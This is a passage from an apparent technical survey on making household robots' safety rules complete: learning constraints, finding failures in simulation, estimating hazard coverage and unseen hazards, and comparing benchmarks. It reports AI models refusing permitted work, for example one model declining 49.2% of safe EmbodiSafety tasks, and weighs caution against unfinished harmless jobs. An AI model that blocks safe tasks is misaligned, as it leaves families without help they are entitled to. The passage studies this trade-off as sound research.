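All three would have prevented the near miss. The first is so narrow that it prevents almost nothing else, while the third would stop the robot from laying a table with a tablecloth. The log alone would favour the first rule, so the engineer also needs variations on the accident. With cold water in the kettle, the towel still slides but nobody could be scalded. On a wooden board, the kettle stays put. With a casserole instead of a kettle, the danger remains. The heat and the loose cloth matter, and the kettle doesn't:

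G(PutsDownHotLiquid → ¬OnLooseCloth)

How broad a rule should be also depends on how bad the harm would be. Three needless refusals a month are worth accepting to avoid a scald, but if the worst outcome were a chipped saucer, a family might prefer the narrow rule.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a failure with an image instead of a written rule. The system compares learned representations of the image and the robot's current state, and a safety filter uses their similarity to measure how close the robot is to that failure. This helps when a failure is hard to describe, but someone still has to decide how similar a state must be to count as a failure. An image of tea running across the worktop might also match a worktop just wiped with a wet cloth.

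### Finding failures in generated video

Engineers can test for failures in simulation instead of waiting for them to happen. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) look for unsafe behaviour with a video world model, a program that predicts what a robot's cameras will see as it moves. They built it by further training Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The model that controls the robot receives a generated image and outputs the robot's next movements, the world model generates the resulting views from four cameras, and the cycle repeats.

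The researchers looked for dangers by using an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's table. Another model discarded scenes in which the picture alone or the request alone would have revealed the problem. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the request was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot touched the hand. In another, the request was to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and the robot closed the lid on them. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

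The laptop case suggests a rule that the robot must check for scissors before closing a laptop. A broader rule would have it check for obstructions, and for anything inside that doesn't belong there, before closing any lid, door or drawer. That rule would also protect a cat asleep in the tumble dryer, a danger the family never thought to mention.

More than 1,600 real trials support the world model's predictions, but they measured task completion, not safety. The world model ranked different control models accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. For safety, Choromanski and colleagues give examples but don't report how many dangers the world model missed or invented. Its videos last eight seconds, people have to score them, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. It also handles contact between objects poorly, particularly small ones, so it might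 not predict a towel sliding under a kettle. An engineer could test that more reliably with a real towel and a kettle of cold water.

### Harms too rare to observe and too serious to try

Severe accidents seldom appear in safe demonstrations. The robot can still learn about some of them if people visibly give something up to avoid them. For example, if a father lets the doorbell ring while his daughter is in the bath, the robot has evidence that he mustn't leave her there. But nobody shows the robot that it mustn't mix bleach with ammonia, because nobody is tempted to do so. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in situations the expert never enters, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which one is right.

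The robot must not fill this gap by trial and error in a home. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* stresses that a robot's mistakes can cause irreversible physical harm. Yet many inverse constraint learning methods let the learner explore, and it may break the unknown constraint while searching for it.

One answer is to explore alternatives without carrying them out. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generate paths that would have scored better on the demonstrator's objective than the one chosen, and treat them as unsafe because the demonstrator did not take them. Their method requires knowing in advance how the robot moves. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn how the robot moves from the safe demonstrations. Their program slightly changes the expert's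 actions, predicts the results and keeps the variations that earn more reward. If the expert's behaviour was the best the rules permitted, any variation that earns more reward must break a rule somewhere.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas it learned overlapped the real ones by 71% on average, compared with 43% for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe runs. On five simulated robots, it produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than that method but didn't eliminate them. Nobody has tested it on a real robot. It also depends on an accurate reward and on predictions that stay accurate in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Because it considers only variations that earn more reward, it finds dangers such as leaving the bath to answer the door, but it would find the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia only if mixing them seemed to clean the bathroom faster.

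A conventional simulator can include a danger whether or not it is tempting, but someone has to build it in. If the simulated cleaning products don't give off gas, the robot can mix them a million times and learn that mixing them is safe.

Another answer is to pool experience across robots. Suppose one kind of accident happens once in a million tasks and each robot does 20 tasks a day. A single robot would encounter it about once every 137 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about every five days. The manufacturer could send a new rule to every home after the first accident, or after the first near miss if a robot reported it.

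The Open X-Embodiment collection, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. But these are meant to teach robots tasks, so they may contain very few accidents. For safety rules, a smaller collection of corrections, stops and near misses would probably be more useful. Families would have to agree to share recordings from their kitchens, and engineers would have to check which rules apply to which robots, because a wheeled robot's record of passing a sleeping dog safely doesn't show that a two-legged robot can step over it.

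## Measuring how many hazards a rule set covers

A family that keeps having to correct its robot will want to know how many rules are still missing. Engineers can estimate this by listing hazardous situations, giving each a weight for how likely and how serious the harm is, and checking which ones the rules prevent:

coverage = total weight of the situations the rules prevent / total weight of all the situations on the list

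### How the list and the weights change the answer

Here is the calculation for the three tea rules, with invented figures. Each weight is the number of accidents multiplied by the severity.

| Situation | Accidents a year in 1,000 homes | Severity | Weight | Do the rules prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unattended stove starts a fire | 2 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| The robot scalds a child with a kettle it is carrying | 4 | 25 | 100 | Yes |
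| A dirty cloth causes food poisoning | 40 | 5 | 200 | Yes |
| A child pulls down a mug of tea | 20 | 20 | 400 | No |
| The robot treads on the dog | 10 | 10 | 100 | No |
| The robot breaks a mug | 100 | 1 | 100 | No |

The rules prevent situations with a weight of 400 out of 1,000, so their coverage is 40%. If every situation counts equally, it is 50%. Weighting by the number of accidents alone gives 26%, mainly because broken mugs are so common. If the engineers limit the scope to human injuries, the last two rows drop out and coverage rises to 50%, or 75% without weights, although the robot is just as dangerous as before.

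Real measurements show the same effect. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes earlier trials by Suokas, who scored HAZOP against two lists of hazards. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that the trials turned up and that it is designed to look for, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports.

Severity weights are also hard to agree on. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement arose because one design used more toxic materials, but a coverage figure weighted by severity would still depend heavily on whose ratings it used.

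### Three stages

A rule set prevents a hazardous situation only if someone has named the hazard, the rule for it is correct, and the robot recognizes the rule's predicates in the room. These are the three ways a rule can fail from the first section, now with numbers. Suppose that a list contains 100 equally weighted hazards. The authors name 90 of them and write correct rules for 90% of those, which leaves 81. The robot recognizes the predicates for 80% of the remainder, which leaves about 65:

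0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

The rate at each stage is fairly high, but the rules still fail for more than a third of the hazards. Improving the last stage would help most. Raising its rate to 0.9 would bring coverage to 73%, while even a perfect list of hazards would bring it only to 72%.

The rates have to be conditional, so engineers measure each stage only on the hazards that passed the one before. If three teams instead measured the stages separately on all 100 hazards and got 90%, 90% and 80%, true coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 60% if no hazard failed more than one stage, and 80% if every hazard that failed either of the first two stages also failed the third.

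*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to score AI models that plan for robots. A model must choose the right type of response (such as refusing, asking or going ahead with precautions), then identify the risk, then propose a workable way of handling it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 16 existing models compared, chose the right response for 72.6% of 1,092 tasks with a single image. It both chose the right response and identified the risk in 69.6%, and passed all three checks in 56.1%. Its score fell 3 points because it misunderstood the risk and 13.5 points because it handled the risk poorly. These checks assess a model's decisions rather than written rules, but engineers could report a rule set's coverage in the same way.

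### Estimating the hazards that no list contains

All these percentages leave out hazards missing from the reference list. Car makers have the same problem. SOTIF, a standard on the safety of a car's intended functions, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard's goal is to minimize the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, and it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Statisticians have several ways to estimate how much remains unseen, and three of them need only simple arithmetic.

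### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of the fish. Engineers can do the same with two teams that look for hazards separately. Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

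The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 hazards, or two-thirds, so the 40 hazards it found in all are probably two-thirds of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams found 50 different hazards, which suggests that 10 remain unfound.

The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found, and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic in a home. Suppose a house has 100 hazards, and 40 of them, such as the hamster in its plastic ball, would not occur to anyone on either team. If the first team finds two-thirds of the other 60 and the second finds half, they will again report 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common. The estimate will still be 60, so the teams will think that 10 hazards remain when the real number is 50.

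The same problem affects two language models. In the earlier example, each model missed 10 of 100 hazards, including 5 that neither could recognize. The formula would leave out those 5 and give a total of 95, almost all of which the models had already found.

Two lists alone can't reveal this bias. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) examined an official estimate of 7,427 killings by US police over eight years. The estimate assumed that two incomplete lists were independent, although a killing that attracted press attention was probably more likely to appear on both. Lum and Ball corrected for this using the overlaps they had found between lists of killings in five other countries, which raised the total to about 10,000. With three or more lists, analysts can estimate the dependence directly. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect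 Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

Caseley and colleagues applied the two-list formula to the military contractors' hazard lists. Halfway through the assessment phase, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, for an estimated total of 67.5. At the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, and the estimate was 46.9, about one more than the 46 they had found. By then the designs had matured, and a different auditor had matched the lists. Matching takes judgement, as when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other had three entries, including inadequate training. An auditor who treats these as the same hazard gets a larger overlap and a smaller estimate.

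For Guiochet's study of the motorized walking frame, the formula gives reassuring estimates that may be too low. The workshop found 6 hazards and HAZOP-UML found 16, including those 6, so the estimated total is 16, with none left to find. Within HAZOP-UML, the use cases led to 14 of the hazards and the messages to 13, with 11 in common, for an estimated total of 16.5. But the same analyst produced both of these lists from diagrams of the same robot, so anything missing from the diagrams was likely to be missing from both.

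### Good-Turing estimation

Once robots are working in homes, engineers can use incident reports instead of hazard lists. Suppose that families report 200 incidents and the engineers sort them into kinds, such as "hot drink within a child's reach". Some kinds appear dozens of times, and 12 appear exactly once. A method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind:

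12 / 200 = 6%

To see why, we can remove one report at random. There is a 12 in 200 chance that the other 199 include nothing like it, so it would have surprised anyone who had read only those. The next report should be about as likely to surprise someone who has read all 200.

The 6% is a share of incidents, so if one task in 500 leads to an incident, a new kind of incident will occur about once in 8,300 tasks. The figure also doesn't measure severity. The new incidents might all be scratched worktops, or they might include a poisoning.

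In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend this estimate to software companies deciding whether to release a product. They argue that it tends to be too high rather than too low, and on average it is. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. But the estimate was too low in 47% of runs, so a company relying on a single estimate could easily underestimate the risk.

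The estimate needs a record of every incident, including repeats. A list with one entry per hazard won't work, because every kind then appears once and the formula gives 100%. The estimate also depends on how engineers define a kind of hazard. If they group all burns together, they might have two kinds seen once and an estimate of 1%, but separating burns by room and container might give them 40 and an estimate of 20%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows a failure to be defined as new if none of the existing fixes would have dealt with it, which suits safety rules well.

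The other main assumption is that past and future incidents are independent draws from the same mixture of homes and tasks. Reports from childless testers are of little use for predicting incidents in a house with a toddler, where the hazards can change within months as the child learns to climb. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the testers and the eventual users only if they know how much more common each sort of task is in one group than in the other. Families also report floods more reliably than near misses, and near misses that no one sees go unreported.

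Engineers will be tempted to check the estimate every week and stop testing the first time it looks low enough, but that week's estimate may be low by chance. Li and colleagues therefore developed an upper bound that stays valid however often engineers check it. In one test on recorded sessions of coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an imperfect automatic judge reduced the number of sessions people had to label to 896, but raised the total number needed to 8,943. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would take about five months to do 3,045, and a household would presumably want a limit far below 10%.

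One example of a kind of incident may not be enough to write a good rule for it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to kinds of incidents with fewer examples than a minimum the engineers choose. If they wanted at least five examples of each kind before trusting a rule, the estimate would include kinds they had seen one to four times.

### The rule of three

Sometimes the record contains no accidents at all. Suppose that a robot has carried 1,000 mugs of tea past a toddler without scalding her. If the true chance of a scald is *p* each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%. For *n* trials:

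(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 1,000 mugs, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. A family that makes four mugs a day makes 1,460 a year, so the record doesn't rule out four scalds a year. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about 3 million mugs without an accident.

A fleet of robots could reach that number quickly, but the trials have to be independent and equally risky. Carrying 300 mugs in each of ten kitchens gives a bound of 0.1% only if all 3,000 trials meet those conditions. If a scald depends mostly on the layout of the kitchen, they are closer to ten trials, and the bound on the share of dangerous kitchens is about 26%. The count also has to start again when a software update changes how the robot carries things. If a parent standing by during the tests caught the mug twice,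 the engineers need to count both catches as accidents, because the parent won't always be there.

Many rare hazards can together be a serious problem even if each one is negligible. If there are 1,000 kinds of accident and each happens once in a million tasks, together they cause one accident in every 1,000 tasks. After 100,000 tasks, engineers would have seen about 95 of these kinds, and perfect rules against all 95 would reduce the accident rate by less than a tenth. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are many rare triggers like these, a company may not be able to afford to find enough of them before release.

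### Combinations and planted hazards

Engineers can also search for gaps systematically, without waiting for incidents. One way is to list every combination of object, person or animal, and activity. With 50 objects, 6 kinds of person or animal, and 20 activities, there are 6,000 combinations, such as "hot mug, toddler, handing over". The engineers decide whether each one is dangerous and check whether a rule applies. Many will be harmless or absurd, but a program can produce the list in seconds, and it will include some that nobody would have thought of.

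Checking all 6,000 combinations on a robot would take a long time, so testers often require only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test, which 1,000 tests can achieve here. One test might have the robot carry a hot mug past a toddler, another hand a hot mug to an adult, and a third hand a spoon to a toddler. Those tests include every pair involved in handing a hot mug to a toddler, but the robot never does that in any of them. Any particular combination has only about a one in six chance of being among the 1,000 tested. It therefore makes sense to test all the combinations for hot, sharp and poisonous objects and only the pairs for the rest.

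Even the full list contains only combinations of the values that someone entered. It would miss the kettle full of vinegar, because what an earlier job left behind is a fourth factor that the list doesn't include. Adding that factor, with ten possible values, would bring the number of combinations to 60,000.

Engineers can also plant hazards that the rules should catch, such as a tea towel beside the stove, a dirty plate in the cupboard or a doll within reach of the kettle, and count how often the robot's checks respond. This tests all three stages together and would expose the missing fire-source tag in the earlier library example. If the rules catch 42 of 50 planted hazards, the success rate is 84%, but that rate applies to other hazards only if they are equally hard to detect. That may not hold, because people tend to plant hazards they can easily picture.

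When a hazard appears also matters. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator for robots that work with networked home devices, describes one benchmark that places hazards in a house before the robot arrives and another in which the robot's own actions create them. In *HomeLoop*, hazards also develop on their own over time. A pot left to boil dry while the robot is upstairs would be an example.

Every planted hazard needs a harmless version, such as the same towel on the far side of the room, because a rule set that forbids everything would catch all 50 hazards but be useless. In EmbodiSafety's single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request but failed to go ahead with 49.2% of the safe tasks.

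### What IS-Bench measures

Most published scores for household safety come from benchmarks. For example, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *IS-Bench* from simulated chores, with 161 scenarios and 388 risks. They gave GPT-4o pictures of household scenes with lists of objects and tasks, and asked it what a robot might do wrong. After removing risks that were very rare or hard to simulate, they had 30 principles, such as keeping flammable things away from a burner, in 10 categories. They then used GPT-4o to look for these risks in existing chores. Where a principle needed more tests, they added an object, such as a bottle of oil on the stove.

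GPT-4o also translated each principle into a condition that the simulator can check and a trigger that determines when to check it. About a quarter of the risks need a precaution before an action, such as making sure a plate is clean before putting an apple on it. The others need one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. The timing matters because if a robot puts the apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene still looks safe. People ran a reference plan for every task to confirm that a robot could complete it safely.

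The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have long overtaken, but the pattern is still informative:

| | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Precautions taken before risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder about safety | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, given the exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder about safety | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
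| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the exact safety conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% |

The models could follow most of the conditions when the prompt listed them, but often failed to identify them otherwise. This is good evidence that naming the hazards matters. But the simulator scored those same conditions, so the second and fourth rows show results with a perfect list, which no real family could supply.

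The simulator can't check nine of the 30 principles, including both about sharp objects. For those nine, a language model judges only whether the robot mentions the risks before planning. The simulator also doesn't model people's activities, so a test can't include a toddler crawling up to the stove. None of the principles mentions children or animals.

IS-Bench scores from different studies may not be comparable either. *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of safety checks for robot planners, uses only the conditions that must hold before an action, and so leaves out about three-quarters of the benchmark's risks.

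### Other household benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes two other well-known tests, SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE, and notes that benchmarks for robots are still mostly set in household simulators. The table compares these two tests with IS-Bench, EmbodiSafety and HomeSafeBench, the test whose annotators marked dangerous combinations of objects and places.

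| Benchmark | Hazards | Source of the right answers | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Bench | 388 risks in 10 categories, including fire, falling objects and food contamination | GPT-4o's drafts, which people filtered and tested | Meeting each condition at the right moment |
| SafeAgentBench | 10 types of physical hazard, in 450 of its 750 tasks | The designers' division of tasks into hazardous and safe | Refusing or avoiding the hazardous tasks |
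| AGENTSAFE | 1,350 hazardous tasks, with instructions grouped under Asimov's three laws | The designers' choice of hazardous tasks | Recognizing, planning for and acting on the danger, as separate stages |
| HomeSafeBench | Fire, electric shock, falls, trips and dangers to children | Human annotators' labels for objects and places | Finding hazards while exploring a house |
| EmbodiSafety | Physical hazards, unclear requests and harmful requests, in homes and elsewhere | GPT-5.6's drafts, which five experts reviewed | Choosing the right response, risk and handling together |

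SENTINEL and SafeManip score robots against formulas written by experts, while ASIMOV-2.0 uses human raters' answers about scenarios drawn partly from injury reports. The benchmarks therefore test different hazards and define success differently. A robot could do well on SafeAgentBench by refusing dangerous requests and still scald someone while carrying out a harmless one, such as making tea.

### Why a benchmark score is not coverage

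A benchmark score is a share of the hazards its designers listed, and most benchmarks count every task equally. They also usually test a model rather than a set of rules, so a pass may reflect the model's existing knowledge, such as that oil burns. The closest thing to a coverage figure in this research comes from Sima and colleagues, who found that about 80% of IS-Bench's risks fell under at least one of their 20 rules. That figure counts every risk equally and applies only to the first stage. Because all 388 risks come from the same 30 principles, it mostly shows how well the 20 general rules match those principles.

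A high score is even less informative when the same family of models wrote both the rules and the test. Suppose a home has 100 hazards and the model can't identify 20 of them. It writes test questions about the other 80 and rules that prevent 72 of those. The rules score 90% on the test but cover only 72% of the hazards. Improving the rules for the 80 tested hazards would raise the score but leave the other 20 uncovered.

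Cui and colleagues checked both the scoring and the reference answers in EmbodiSafety. GPT-5 had judged the models' answers, so they had Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash rescore five of the models, and no score changed by more than 1.5 points. Three additional experts answered 320 questions without seeing the reference answers, and the majority agreed with the reference more than 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the judging is fair and most of the reference answers are right. The checks don't address missing hazards, because GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and the experts who reviewed them could keep, correct or remove a scenario but not add one.

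A fairer test would use hazards that come from a different source than the rules do. Engineers could test a language model's rules against accident reports, as Suokas did with HAZOP. Or, before showing residents the rules, they could ask them to list the near misses they remember, because people who have read the rules will tend to think of hazards the rules already mention.

### Comparing the sources with each other

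No one seems to have tested hazard analysis, standards, expert libraries, knowledge bases, language models, injury records and residents against the same list of household hazards. The nearest studies didn't involve household robots, and they compared only two or three ways of doing hazard analysis, such as Guiochet's workshop and guide words, or experts with and without ChatGPT. Published results therefore don't show which source covers the most hazards, or which two would work best together.

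The experiment would be fairly simple to design. One group could compile a few hundred hazardous situations from home visits, accident reports, vets' records and residents' near misses. Other groups, without seeing the list, would each write rules from one source, and independent judges would decide which situations each rule set prevented and how many harmless tasks it blocked. Several groups would have to use each source, to separate the effect of the source from differences between the people using it. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, a guide for developers of healthcare robots, notes that the results of hazard identification depend on the analyst's experience, the time available and who else takes part.

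Such an experiment would also produce several lists for capture-recapture, but the formula might overestimate how many hazards remain, the reverse of its usual bias. Injury records include scalds and poisonings but not the great-grandmother's jug, while residents mention the jug and forget the bleach. Because the two sources cover different kinds of hazards, their lists overlap little, which inflates the estimate.

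## Whether any source can be complete

If a manufacturer merged the rules from every source, from hazard analysis to residents, the resulting list would cover more than any single source does. Whether it could cover everything depends partly on how many different situations can arise in a home.

### Counting the combinations

If a home contains 300 types of object, they form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. With 20 situations for each pair, such as carrying, heating or storing the two together, there are 897,000 cases. An engineer who judged one case a minute would need more than seven years of full-time work. This count ignores contents, history and people. If every object can be clean, dirty, hot or wet, each pair comes in 16 versions and the total passes 14 million.

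*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* calls it infeasible to list all the constraints that depend on what objects mean. In *SayDo*, a benchmark for AI models that control robots, Alt (2026) likewise says that no specification can list every context. They are right about lists of cases, but a rule set doesn't need a separate rule for each case. Most of the 897,000 cases are harmless, and one rule about flammable things and flames covers thousands of the others.

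A language model could judge the cases much faster than an engineer, but if it were wrong about 1% of them, it would make nearly 9,000 mistakes, and nobody would know which ones. Models may also be weak at judging combinations. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models that are now well out of date. They were almost always right when a single sensor reading passed its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit.

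### The lamp and the pitcher

"Desk lamp and glass pitcher" is one of the 44,850 pairs, and anyone checking the list would reasonably mark it as harmless. But in the earlier example from Tsai and colleagues, the lamp's cord has caught around the pitcher's handle, so moving one drags the other. Knowing more about either object wouldn't help the robot, because the danger comes from the cord's position.

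AI researchers call a general version of this difficulty the ramification problem. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) explains that an action may have several effects that depend on one another, and that stating them all is a huge task. Moving the lamp moves the cord, which moves the pitcher, which may spill water into a socket.

A rule can cover such cases if it refers to the connection instead of the objects:

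G(Moves(Object) → ¬WouldDrag(Object, Breakable))

This would also protect a mug with a headphone cable looped around it. But the robot still has to notice the cord, and even then it may fail to predict what a pull would do to the pitcher. Tsai and colleagues suggest a test that keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same, and varies only whether moving the lamp can pull the pitcher. A robot that behaves the same way in both versions is ignoring the cord, however many rules it has.

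### Exceptions to every rule

A rule that covers the right cases can still be harmful in some of them. For example, a rule might require the robot to stay in the kitchen while the stove is on and no adult is there. If the toddler falls into the garden pond and the stove knob sticks, the rule keeps the robot beside the stove. The designers could add "unless someone is in danger elsewhere", but that exception would need an exception too, because the robot might leave a pan of smoking oil when the toddler is crying over a broken toy.

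The difficulty of writing a complete safety rule is a form of the qualification problem, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy described for actions. In *Circumscription*, he uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and somebody can always think of another requirement. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) treats the problem as more practical than technical, because writing down every precondition is impractical and sometimes impossible. This doesn't prove that no complete rule exists, but a rule that nobody can write would make little difference to a family.

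Adding exceptions can also make rules worse, as it did when a model amended Asimov's laws ten times. The researchers who ran that experiment accept that no constitution is perfect.

McCarthy's answer was to assume by default that the boat works, unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. People reason like this all the time, and a robot that didn't would never start a job. But he describes the results as conjectures, which are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Someone solving a river-crossing puzzle can assume there is no bridge because the puzzle doesn't mention one, but on a real riverbank that is only a guess. Similarly, a robot that assumes the kettle contains water, because nothing in its records suggests otherwise, will make tea with vinegar if someone has left vinegar in the kettle.

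### Rules about mechanisms of harm

The best reason for optimism is that very different accidents often hurt people in the same few ways, so a rule about a mechanism of injury, such as heat or poison, covers objects that nobody has listed.

| Mechanism | Rule | An unlisted object it covers | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Leave nothing that could burn within a child's reach | A hair straightener | How hot it is |
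| Height | Leave nothing heavy on an unstable edge | A marble bust | How much it weighs and whether it will tip |
| Sharpness | Never hand anything over blade first | A broken mug | Which edges can cut |
| Poison | Leave nothing poisonous where a child or pet could eat it | A vase of lilies, which are toxic to cats | What it is and who might eat it |

About 80% of the risks in one household benchmark fell under at least one of just 20 general rules. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* describes hazards with only five relations: above, below, inside, between and colliding. A vision-language model names two objects and the relation to avoid, and software then marks a danger zone and steers the robot's arm around it. Averaged over six simulated scenes, the arm finished the job without entering a danger zone in 81% of runs, compared with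 52% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. But the five relations can't express hazards that grow with time or depend on earlier actions, such as those from a dirty cloth. The researchers leave these to future work.

The list of four mechanisms would need more entries, such as choking, drowning, strangulation and electric shock. It could probably be nearly complete for physical injury, since there are far fewer ways to injure a body than there are pairs of objects. The last column of the table would be harder to complete. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and that a camera may not show voltage, contamination or friction. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* gives the example of a robot with no sense of smell, which can't tell that milk has gone off before serving it. Engineers can add a thermal sensor fairly easily, but no ordinary household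 sensor identifies every poison.

General rules therefore turn much of the problem of missing rules into a problem of grounding, or connecting the words of a rule to actual objects and situations. They also need exceptions, because a robot that kept everything hot away from everyone couldn't serve a hot meal.

### Completeness within a declared scope

A manufacturer could also narrow its robot's declared use, for example to making hot drinks in one mapped kitchen, with one kettle, while no small child is in the room. Engineers could then go through every step and have a reasonable chance of finding nearly all the hazards.

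Software can guarantee that part of this search is complete. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) automates STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for dangerous commands. A conventional program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and a language model fills the slots. With one controller, 12 commands and four types, there would be 48 slots. The model couldn't skip any of them, but it could fill one with a bad answer. The engineer supplies the list of commands and the description of the system, so the analysis can cover that whole description and still miss something the engineer left out, such as a dog in the home.

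The robot must also recognize when it is outside its scope. If the toddler walks in while the kettle is boiling, the robot can't simply stop, because it may be holding the kettle. Tsai and colleagues accept that narrowing a robot's uses can rule out conditions it can't handle, but they want even an abandoned job to end safely. The specification therefore needs rules for leaving the scope, and those rules must cover the conditions the manufacturer hoped to exclude.

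A robot with a narrow scope is also hard to sell. According to Fortune (2026), 1X has a remote employee take over its household robot, Neo, for complicated jobs such as cleaning the bathroom. The robot does less by itself, but customers can still ask for those jobs. However, the operator may also overlook hazards, and sees the family's home through the robot's cameras. OODA Loop reported before the planned launch that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Until a company specifies them, nobody can check whether its rules are complete for those functions.

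### Treating unknowns as unsafe

The opposite of McCarthy's default is to treat anything uncertain as dangerous until somebody has checked it. Tsai and colleagues recommend a version of this that treats an unresolved fact as unknown rather than safe. If the robot looks again and still can't tell where the lamp's cord runs, it must either act in a way that would be safe wherever the cord is or put off the job.

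A more cautious robot refuses and asks questions more often. Alt measured this trade-off by having six models control a simulated robot arm. Each task had one version with a hidden danger and one without. In one task, somebody asks the robot to clear away a knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. When controlling the robot step by step, every model either acted dangerously in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished. GPT-6 Astra, for example, acted dangerously in no more than 10% of hazardous episodes but left 28% of harmless tasks unfinished. However, 37% of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement, so caution doesn't explain all of them. The figures for individual models are also rough, because there were only eleven tasks.

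Better information can reduce refusals without making the robot less careful. In the risk-field experiments, a model that received a written description of the scene wrongly rejected 54 of 183 acceptable jobs. When it received a photograph instead, it rejected none of them. With either input, it refused all 96 jobs that were dangerous however the robot did them. The test used only nine scenarios, but it suggests that some refusals come from missing facts and that a cautious robot should look again before asking a person to decide. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* warns that a robot that hands over too many decisions can overwhelm the people it is meant to help.

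More fundamentally, this default works only when the robot has a doubt, and nothing prompts it to check the closed kettle full of vinegar. The designers could require the robot to confirm the contents of every container before using it, but that would catch the vinegar only because somebody had put "contents" on the list of facts to check. That list can have gaps, just as a list of hazards can.

### Whether the rules still fit

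Even a complete specification could soon become wrong. Tsai and colleagues use the term "protection validity" for whether the robot's active constraints still correctly express the safety requirement, given the present context and relevant history. A related property, "protection viability", is whether the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

Suppose the robot finds the lamp's cord free and gets permission to move the lamp. While the robot is away answering the door, a child winds the cord around the pitcher. The requirement not to break the pitcher hasn't changed, but the earlier check no longer shows that the lamp is safe to move. If the robot relies on that check, it loses validity. If it notices the cord only after it has begun to pull, and either letting go or stopping would tip the pitcher, it has lost viability.

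This distinction suggests a more realistic goal than a complete list of constraints. A family might be able to agree on a fairly complete list of what to protect, such as people, the dog and the pitcher. The robot would then work out the constraints for each situation and update them when something changed. It would still depend on a model to identify what matters, so the gaps would be in the robot's judgement instead of the written rules. The proposal rests on thought experiments, and Tsai and colleagues report no tests of it.

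### Which gaps another source can fill

Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons.

| Hazard | Who or what would probably miss it | What could supply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hands a toddler hot tea | Injury records, because adults rarely do this | Hazard analysis with guide words |
| Someone mixes bleach and ammonia | Residents and demonstrations | Official advice on chemicals |
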